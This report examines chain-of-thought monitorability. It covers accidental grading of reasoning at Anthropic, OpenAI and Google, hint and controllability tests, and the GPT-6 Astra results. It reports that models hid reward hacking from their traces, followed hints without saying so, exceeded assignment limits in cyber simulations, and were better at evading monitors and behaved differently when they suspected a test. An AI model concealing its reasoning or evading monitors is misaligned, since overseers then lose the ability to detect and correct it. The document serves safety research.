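The strength of the limit on changes can reverse the result. In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-32B in the same way and counted how often it mentioned in its traces that it might be facing a test. The rate rose from 11.8% to 28.1% with a strong limit but fell to 7.2% with a weak one. Compliance with harmful requests dropped sharply from 34.2% to 11.5% with the strong limit and 5.3% with the weak one, although the reward didn't take refusals into account. The researchers couldn't establish whether the strongly limited model had become more suspicious or more open about its suspicions.

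## Accidents at AI companies: reasoning exposed to graders by mistake

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported training runs in which a grader could read reasoning traces, usually because of a mistake. These natural experiments show what can happen in a company's own training, which involves far more reinforcement learning than most published experiments. But because nobody planned them, the company often has no matching run without the mistake for comparison.

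### What the companies say about grading reasoning

OpenAI's policy against grading the chain of thought dates from the launch of o1, when the company wrote that it could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto the model's reasoning. It has since built a system that searches its training runs for graders that have access to that reasoning.

In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on a model released in October 2026, Google writes that "we avoid training directly against our monitors" and that it doesn't use the monitors' verdicts as a training signal. It calls monitoring the chain of thought one of its most effective techniques and urges other developers to keep their models' reasoning transparent. The blogger thezvi, in a commentary on the report titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, thinks practices like these have not yet put enough pressure on reasoning traces to do much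 damage. But he thinks monitoring is getting harder for other reasons, possibly including indirect pressure.

Google still uses what its monitors find to repair flawed training tasks. This is much safer than lowering the reward, but it has a subtler drawback. Suppose a model uses two exploits equally often and mentions only one in its trace. The monitor finds that one, engineers fix the task, and the trace mentions none of the cheating that remains.

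Anthropic's position has been less clear. The best account comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that has reviewed the accidents at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* concludes that keeping traces monitorable was not a top priority for Anthropic, because the company's case for the safety of its models did not rely much on reading the traces. However, Anthropic describes its more recent exposures as technical errors, which implies that it meant to avoid them.

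In July 2025, researchers from the major American AI companies and from safety organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper asking developers of the most advanced models to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, counts 41 authors and reads the request as a gentle way of saying that giving up this safeguard would be highly dangerous. However, the request is mild enough that a developer could consider the effect on monitorability and still grade the traces.

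### Three exposures at Anthropic

Anthropic let its training process grade the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, a model it released in 2025. Redwood cites a pilot risk report from Anthropic (2025) for this. It seems to have happened because of confusion about whether the company wanted to keep reasoning out of grading at all, so this case is only partly an accident. Redwood credits Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with clarifying this.

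A technical error then exposed reasoning traces to graders during the training of Claude Opus 4.6. The error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes (single attempts at a training task), concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic noticed it and reported it.

In the largest incident, which came to light with Claude Mythos Preview, another technical error exposed the reasoning trace to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. Opus 4.6 therefore had two separate errors, and Anthropic had found the smaller one without discovering the larger.

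The error occurred only in office work, tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics environments, according to a description quoted in a reader's comment on Redwood's post.

The 8% is the share of episodes in which a grader could have reacted to the trace, whether or not it did. If a grader receives the whole response but only compares the final number with a stored answer of 21, the exposure is harmless. If the grader is a language model judging whether the work looks careful, the trace might affect the score a great deal.

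Because the error affected only certain tasks, the others can serve as a rough control group. Researchers could compare how openly Mythos Preview reasons on office work with how openly it reasons on software engineering, where the error didn't occur. The reader who quoted the passage suggested a similar comparison. The result would be hard to interpret, since the tasks differ in other ways and obfuscation can spread beyond the tasks used in training. If researchers found no difference, the exposure could have had no effect, or it could have changed the traces on all tasks.

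### Redwood's criticism of Anthropic

Redwood Research objected more to the error being repeated than to the damage it caused. It argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the first technical error. It estimated that one person could have noticed the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks would have taken about two weeks of work. That process could have protected Mythos Preview.

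Redwood openly speculates that the mistakes happened because many teams build training tasks in parallel, any team can accidentally expose the reasoning to graders, and perhaps nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks.

The wider worry is that companies will accidentally train on safety measurements that they deliberately exclude from training to keep them reliable. A reassuring result from such a measurement could then mean little. For example, if test scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving leak into its training, the model may learn to recognise tests. Redwood expects mistakes like these to become more likely as companies hand more development work to AI systems, and more dangerous as models improve.

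Redwood was much less concerned about the direct harm. It thought the main result was somewhat less reason to trust the reasoning traces of models that were not very dangerous anyway. It did not consider the incidents representative of Anthropic's safety work, and thought the company was more careful with the measures its safety case depended on.

Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, also guessed that Claude models put less of their reasoning into the trace than OpenAI's models do. He blamed Anthropic's training for much of this. He thought the main cause was closer to spillover than to the accidents, because Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its output, and sometimes thinks in the output. The saved examples that Anthropic trains on before reinforcement learning might also show models reasoning without writing it down.

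In the same post, Redwood prematurely praised OpenAI for apparently keeping this kind of pressure off its models' reasoning.

### OpenAI's search of its past training runs

OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that language models used as graders had read reasoning traces during the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI found the problem when it built its automatic detector and ran it on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes.

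OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research and added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes two main lines of evidence that the exposure did little harm.

OpenAI tested whether seeing the trace changed the scores. It compared the grader that could see traces with versions that had slightly different instructions and no access to traces. The grader with access agreed with the others about as often as they agreed with each other.

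OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on the score. The rerun is closer to a controlled experiment than anything in the Anthropic cases.

OpenAI also tested how much grading it takes to change a trace. It trained models with deliberate pressure on properties of the trace, such as how confident it sounds, and found that various amounts of training weren't enough to change them. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had. Redwood found this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but pointed out that other properties might change faster.

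Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have added about releasing these models. But that judgement depends on trusting OpenAI, which in several places said something was fine without sharing the evidence. The reviewer said the post would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

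### Whether a rare admission could vanish unnoticed

The remaining concern is about things that models rarely write. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes. The grader lowers the model's score in those episodes and ignores the reasoning in all the others. During training, the model stops mentioning the goals but keeps them. The rest of its reasoning doesn't change, so its monitorability score stays the same.

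The share of all episodes in which the grader would penalise such an admission is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 1.5 in 100,000. Redwood prints the result as 1.5e-4, which is 15 in 100,000 and ten times too high. The printed figure fits a different case in the review's footnotes, where seeing the trace changes the grader's verdict 1% of the time.

Redwood derives that 1% from the limits of OpenAI's comparison. Suppose two graders that can't see the trace disagree on 3% of responses because their instructions differ. If a grader that can see the trace also disagrees with them on about 3%, it looks normal, even if seeing the trace causes a third of those disagreements. Disagreements caused by wording may be close to random, but seeing the trace could lower the reward for the same kind of admission each time, and a model can learn to avoid such admissions. Redwood suggests a more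 sensitive measure, the average difference in reward between graders with and without access to the trace, divided by the standard deviation of the reward.

The corrected figure weakens the scenario but doesn't rule it out, because the training runs are so large. OpenAI treats the size of its runs as a commercial secret, but Redwood guesses that this one might have involved ten trillion tokens. At that size, 1.5 in 100,000 would be 150 million tokens, or 15,000 responses of 10,000 tokens each. In the terminal puzzle described earlier, 10,000 episodes were enough for a penalty on the output to spill over into the reasoning. That model was far smaller and received the penalty much more often, so the comparison shows only that 15,000 responses is not obviously negligible.

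Redwood acknowledges a good objection to the scenario. If a model mentioned such goals in one out of every 1,000 traces, someone reading 3,000 random traces from early in training would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention. OpenAI's staff and its monitors may well have read enough traces to rule the scenario out. The staff told Redwood they considered it unlikely but could not share their reasons. The objection is weaker for less striking admissions, which a reader might not flag.

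Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the exposure had suppressed mentions of misaligned goals, or something similarly concerning. Even if it had, Redwood expected the trace to reveal most attempts at harmful actions, because the model would still have to plan them. But developers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals, and later models trained partly on its outputs might also pick up the problem.

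### Google's small training run

Google's accident caused the clearest damage. In October 2026, the company reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's reasoning as well during a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

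*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's safety report. During training, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks rose in line with the 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start the figures are roughly:

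| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while the number of hacks the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, much less than the 61% drop in hacking-related words. The two drops can differ because a model can go from discussing a hack at length to mentioning it once, and can also use such words when it isn't hacking. But anyone who tracked only the words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half when it had increased.

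Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the exposed run. It is weaker evidence about what caused the 26% rise, because models often learn to exploit a flawed check whether or not anyone grades their reasoning. The comparison also uses only one pair of runs, and runs with identical settings differed widely in Zhou and Tao's experiments.

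### Why the cases came out differently

The cases differ in how many episodes the mistake affected, what the grader punished and what the company measured afterwards, so these results are not enough to conclude that OpenAI's models resist the pressure and Google's don't.

The filtering example from earlier shows how the share of exposed episodes matters. Suppose traces that admit to something are just as successful as other traces, except that a grader that can see an admission always cancels the reward. If the grader sees a share e of the traces, each round of filtering multiplies the odds of an admission by 1 − e:

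| Share of episodes exposed | Rounds until the odds of an admission halve |
|---|---|
| 8% (Anthropic's largest incident) | 8 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 46 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the smaller error in Opus 4.6) | 6,900 |

In this simple model, a rare admission fades as fast as a common one, but the real rates could be very different. For instance, Anthropic's smaller error occurred near the end of training, when Redwood thinks the effect on the finished model may be especially strong.

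The table also assumes the harshest possible grader. Google's came closest, because it penalized shortcuts and a trace that mentions taking one is direct evidence. OpenAI's comparison suggests that the trace had little effect on its grader's scores. A grader that checks whether a spreadsheet has the right totals has no particular reason to penalize an admission, even when it can read the trace. For Anthropic's largest incident, the exposed graders' criteria matter at least as much as the 8%.

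Google also measured the same behavior its grader had punished, and that behavior was common. Among 1,000 hacks, the number of silent ones would rise from 112 to 364, which is easy to detect. But if an admission appears in only 0.1% of traces, and OpenAI read 1,000 traces after training, it would have a 37% chance of finding no admissions even if training had changed nothing. An ordinary evaluation therefore can't distinguish an unchanged model from one that has learned not to make such admissions.

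The results are consistent with one mechanism acting at different strengths. Google's run shows that accidentally grading a model's reasoning can hide cheating in a company's own training, but it doesn't show how much hiding, if any, the exposures at OpenAI and Anthropic caused.

### Altering the trace to see whether the reward moves

A company can look for this mistake without waiting for the model to change. In its post on Anthropic, Redwood Research suggests taking random episodes, altering only the chain of thought, and checking whether the reward changes.

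Suppose a response to the divisor problem uses Euclid's algorithm and answers 21. The auditor replaces the reasoning with "I'll just guess 21", keeps the answer, and runs the grader on both versions. If the reward depends only on the answer, the two scores should be the same. If the altered version scores lower, the grader has access to the reasoning and the reasoning affects the score.

If the grader is a program that always scores the same input the same way, a single score that changes when the trace is altered proves that the trace affects the score. A language model used as a grader may score the same text differently each time, so the auditor has to grade the unaltered version repeatedly to learn how much the scores vary by chance. If their standard deviation is one point out of ten, it takes about 800 pairs of scores, each with one score for the altered version and one for the unaltered,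 before an average shift of 0.1 points is twice its standard error. Redwood also imagines a grader whose score moves by one point in only 1% of cases. That is an average shift of 0.01 points, which would take about 80,000 pairs to detect.

Choosing the right alteration can greatly reduce these numbers. For example, a grader might penalize any mention of seeking power but not changes in style. An auditor would probably catch this by inserting such a mention into 100 traces, but would miss it by only rephrasing them. The method suits Redwood's scenario about OpenAI because the auditor can write the rare admission into the trace instead of waiting for a model to produce it. OpenAI could run this test on its old grader.

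A simpler check is to read what the grader receives. Redwood estimates that reading 100 random inputs would probably have exposed Anthropic's 8% error, if the reader knew that traces shouldn't be there. The chance that such a sample includes at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92^100, or 99.98%. For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance is about 1%, and raising it to 95% would take about 30,000 inputs. That is too many for a person to reasonably read, though software can search them for misplaced traces. Since the smaller error was concentrated near the end of training, sampling that stage more heavily would also help.

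Neither check works well until a company has a representative sample of its training tasks, and it may not have one until after it has trained a model on them. Checking at that point can still help prevent the same mistake in the next model's training.

Both checks would also miss pressure that reaches the trace without a grader reading it. Redwood Research considers two such routes at least as worrying as OpenAI's accident: spillover from rewards on the output, and training on text saved from earlier models, which can pass on undiscovered habits of concealment. A reader of the review added that saved traces might do harm even if the earlier model reasoned openly, by teaching the new model that its reasoning should look nice. The reader guessed that this matters little if the training on saved text comes before reinforcement learning.

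## Measurements of released models: what their reasoning still reveals

Researchers can test a finished model without knowing how its developer trained it. They set up a case where they know what influenced the answer, then check whether someone reading the reasoning trace could tell. For most large commercial models, this still requires the developer's help, because outsiders can't read the raw trace.

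### Hints that change the answer

The simplest version is the hint test. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours an option it didn't choose, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The trace passes if it mentions the hint. The score includes only the cases where the model switches.

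Anthropic ran this test on two models in April 2025. According to an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where the model had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers and didn't mention the hints.

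The rate depends on the kind of hint and on who scores the traces. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports the share of traces that acknowledged five kinds of hint, once with Claude Sonnet as the judge and once with a separate scoring pipeline:

| Kind of hint | Claude Sonnet as judge | Scoring pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (social pressure) | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy (social pressure) | 53.9% | 97.3% |
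| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader (rule-breaking) | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical (rule-breaking) | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The ranking of hint types depends on how acknowledgment was judged. In the first column, models acknowledge breaking rules more often than giving in to social pressure, which would help a safety monitor if it held, but the pipeline ranked sycophancy highest. Models also differed widely, and with Sonnet as the judge, gpt-oss-120b acknowledged only 16.7% of the consistency hints. So the higher rates in this table don't show that models have become more open since Anthropic's test, which used other models, hints and judges.

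### What a missing mention proves

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), published at the ACL language-processing conference in July 2026, argues that the hint test confuses unfaithful traces with incomplete ones. An unfaithful trace misrepresents how the model reached its answer, while an incomplete one leaves something out, as any short account of a large computation must.

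They first repeated the test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the traces behind switched answers didn't mention the hint. When they replaced each of those traces with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so those traces had affected the answer. They also made the models unlearn individual reasoning steps. For one Llama model, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step that the answer depended on.

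Another experiment separated the two routes by which a hint can act. Write x for the question, x_h for the question with the hint, c and c_h for the traces the model writes in each case, and p for the probability of the hinted answer:

- Direct effect: p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
- Indirect effect: p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer starts at 10%. If it rises to 30% when the hint appears beside the old trace, the direct effect is 20 points. If it rises to 35% when the new trace appears without the hint, the indirect effect is 25 points. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect for all three small models on every data set, even though the traces never mentioned the professor.

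This is good evidence that the traces influenced the answers, but it doesn't help a safety monitor much. A trace that argues for the professor's answer without mentioning the professor can have a large indirect effect, but it wouldn't show a monitor where the answer came from.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentioned the hint. For a small Gemma model with the professor hint, that chance reached almost 90% with 16 traces. They take the increase as a sign that the model registered the hint but often didn't write it down. But if every trace is equally likely to mention the hint, 90% for 16 traces means only about 13% for one, and a monitor usually reads one trace. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or in marked example answers.

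Their judge of whether a trace mentioned the hint was inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of the analyses on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

### OpenAI's monitorability suite

Hint tests cover one kind of influence. In December 2025 OpenAI published a set of 13 evaluations with 24 environments between them, described in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). They come in three types:

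- **Intervention:** the researchers change something, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the answer.
- **Process:** a problem has only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome property:** the researchers can measure something about the result, such as whether the code cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

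The score is the true positive rate times the true negative rate, which Xiong and colleagues later used in their training experiments. If 5% of responses cheat, a monitor that never raises an alert classifies 95% of them correctly but scores 0 × 1 = 0. Tossing a coin for each response scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, so a score near 0.25 is no better than chance.

The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, which makes different tests easier to compare. But it also doesn't show how much work it would take to review the alerts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses cheat, and a monitor catches 40 of them but also flags 95 of the other 950. The monitor scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, but only 40 of its 135 alerts are correct.

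In intervention tests, some answers would have changed even without the intervention, which adds noise to the score. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the data sets and a filter that makes the score less sensitive to this noise.

OpenAI found most leading models fairly easy to monitor in late 2025. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. Scores were very low on Scruples, a test of reasoning about sycophancy. As a check on the method, the full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that the test suite can detect simple models deliberately trained to obfuscate their reasoning.

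Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed a simpler measure in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A language model rates existing traces for legibility and coverage, the two ratings that Anwar and colleagues later used to study length penalties. The method needs no hints or planted temptations, and the leading models they tested scored highly. But a trace can be clear and sufficient to reach the answer even if the model reached it another way. Emmons and colleagues present the method as a complement to tests with deliberately evasive models.

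### Trace length, model size and reinforcement learning

In OpenAI's suite, longer reasoning traces were easier to monitor. Monitoring scores also improved when the researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint, and gave the monitor the new reasoning. This helped especially with models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. Scores improved less when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the question, so the models disclosed more in their reasoning than in their replies.

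To study the effect of model size, OpenAI pretrained a family of models with amounts of computing power that varied by a factor of 100, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming. A small model that reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor. A larger network does more computation per token, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down.

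Choosing the smaller model means using more computing power per answer and perhaps losing a little accuracy. OpenAI calls this a monitorability tax, the term Baker and colleagues used for what developers give up by leaving the trace untrained. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

OpenAI also tracked the score during two of its large reinforcement learning runs. The score rose in the early steps, as it did in Xiong and colleagues' much smaller experiments, and then changed little. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at that scale did not materially harm monitorability, but warned that much larger runs might.

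### Whether a model can shape its trace on request

A trace that reveals a lot today might stop doing so if the model had a reason to hide something. Controllability tests are meant to measure how well a model can control what it writes in its trace, before that ability causes trouble. Researchers give the model an ordinary problem and an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word, and count how often it complies.

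OpenAI and researchers at several universities tested 13 reasoning models this way in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gives scores from 0.1% to a maximum of 15.4% for "any current frontier model". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, that model was among the 13. Both figures could be right, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a year old by then and OpenAI may not have counted it as current.

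The models were far better at controlling their answers than their reasoning traces, scoring between 37.8% and 69.3% on answers, according to The Decoder. They usually understood the instruction about the trace. For example, when GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" in its trace, it used the word, noted the slip, and then used it four more times.

Larger open models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, and all models had less when they reasoned for longer. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its controllability score by at most four points. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had the largest effect. The score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model fell by more than a factor of ten during such training on mathematics. This makes sense if the reward depended only on solving the problem, since a trace that followed an odd instruction would have earned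 nothing extra. OpenAI said it didn't yet know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low.

### The reversal with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives these controllability scores for traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
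| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase appeared on all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. OpenAI compared traces of similar length because short traces are easier to control and Astra tends to write them. But if Astra needs 1,000 tokens only for harder questions, its traces in the table come from harder questions than the other models' do. The March study found that harder tasks lower controllability, so the real gap may be larger.

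Astra's traces were also less informative in the monitorability suite, scoring lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, though the gap narrowed for longer traces. OpenAI attributes most of the overall difference to short traces that left out the evidence a monitor needs, including some that were empty or nearly empty.

Astra still trailed Sol on two tests, even at similar reasoning lengths. In one, a patient's opinion shifted the model's answers to health questions, but the trace gave reasons that appeared independent of that opinion. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better on that test with Astra than with Sol.

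Other differences between the two models had little to do with openness. On one test, Sol's score from actions and outputs was lower mostly because the monitor missed two cases. On another, the monitor flagged innocent responses because Sol's traces mentioned temporary hacks that Sol had later undone.

Astra's reasoning traces still reveal a good deal. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks where it could attack targets outside its assignment. In a subset of runs likely to provoke such attacks, Astra discussed the limits of its assignment in every trace, yet often exceeded them. The traces therefore show that Astra had considered the limits, which its actions alone might not show. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text.

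### Capability, recurrent depth or training

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, called the drop in monitorability a by-product of more intelligent models. OpenAI's measurements are consistent with this. Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models with its reasoning switched off, and across models this ability rose along with controllability. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post, cites AISI's estimate that, without a reasoning trace, Astra can solve half of a set of mathematics tasks of up to about 30 minutes, nearly eight times the length its closest competitor could manage.

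A model that doesn't need its reasoning trace to answer a question can write anything in it. OpenAI gave Astra a history question and told it to think about something else. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk in its trace, then answered correctly. GPT-5.5 Thinking, given the same instruction, worked on the question anyway. On questions like this, a controllability score partly measures how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

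A rival explanation is recurrent depth, in which a transformer runs some of its layers several times, instead of once, before it produces the next token. For example, a looped 40-layer transformer that runs 20 of its layers four times does 100 layers' worth of computation per token, and none of the extra work appears as text. The news site Forkast says that Astra uses recurrent depth and that this makes its traces less legible. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, treats Astra's design as a matter of rumour and questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning.

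OpenAI writes that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the difference in controllability. Results from the earlier models give this some support. Measured in odds, controllability rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and about eightfold from GPT-5.6 to Astra. If Astra was the first of the three to use recurrent depth, something else must have caused the first increase.

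However, OpenAI's statement is about controllability, and monitorability can also fall because a model writes less. OpenAI's later paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examined what a model can do without a reasoning trace and how well it can control one, as proxies for monitorability. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without a trace, as did lower perplexity in the base model, meaning that it predicted text better. Recurrent depth could therefore reduce the reasoning available to a monitor even if it has no effect on controllability.

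The third explanation is training done after the base model is built. OpenAI reports that Astra's controllability rose over the course of reinforcement learning, unlike that of previous models. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the trace caused the rise, so the rise doesn't appear to be another accident like those it disclosed in May. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability.

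This doesn't contradict the March result, whose reinforcement learning evidence came from a small open model trained on mathematics. A company's training covers many more kinds of task, including some that reward following instructions about the answer, and that skill could carry over to instructions about the trace. Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to solve more problems with little writing, which would leave it freer to follow instructions about the trace. Either explanation would fit the published scores, but there is no direct evidence for either in Astra's case.

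Comparing released models can't show what causes differences in controllability. Each release may change the data, size, architecture and reinforcement learning together, and anything that increased from GPT-5.5 to Astra will correlate with controllability across three models. Isolating one cause would require training two versions of a model that differ in a single respect, preferably more than once each, which is very expensive at this scale.

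Even if the cause of higher controllability were clear, it might not explain why monitoring gets worse. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the November tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI calls both of its measures imperfect proxies, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. It reports that its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to a company summary that Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

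### When the full trace made a monitor worse

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one test, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, a result that the earlier suite gave no reason to expect.

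Exame notes that OpenAI's safety report doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor got worse. If both percentages are rounded shares of the same records, there were at least 37 records. With exactly 37, the monitor would have missed 7 violations in one condition and 19 in the other. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, unless many of the records were near-copies of a few situations.

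A plausible explanation is that the monitor accepted a convincing justification in the trace. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, which would make a justification written by one Astra model especially persuasive to another. Testing this would require monitors from other companies, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process full traces. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

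The result comes from one monitor, one monitored model and one simulation, whereas in OpenAI's suite, reading the trace helped in almost every setting. Both findings can be true because a trace can contain useful evidence and still mislead a particular monitor.

Both results may also fail to carry over to ordinary use because models that suspect a test may act differently in it, and their traces may differ too. Exame describes a November study in which OpenAI counted how often six of its models wrote that they suspected a test. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

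A developer can guard against misleading traces by running the monitor twice, once with the trace and once without, and raising an alert if either run flags a violation. In AISI's simulation, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations. It would also produce more false alarms, and the published figures don't include how often either run flagged innocent behaviour.
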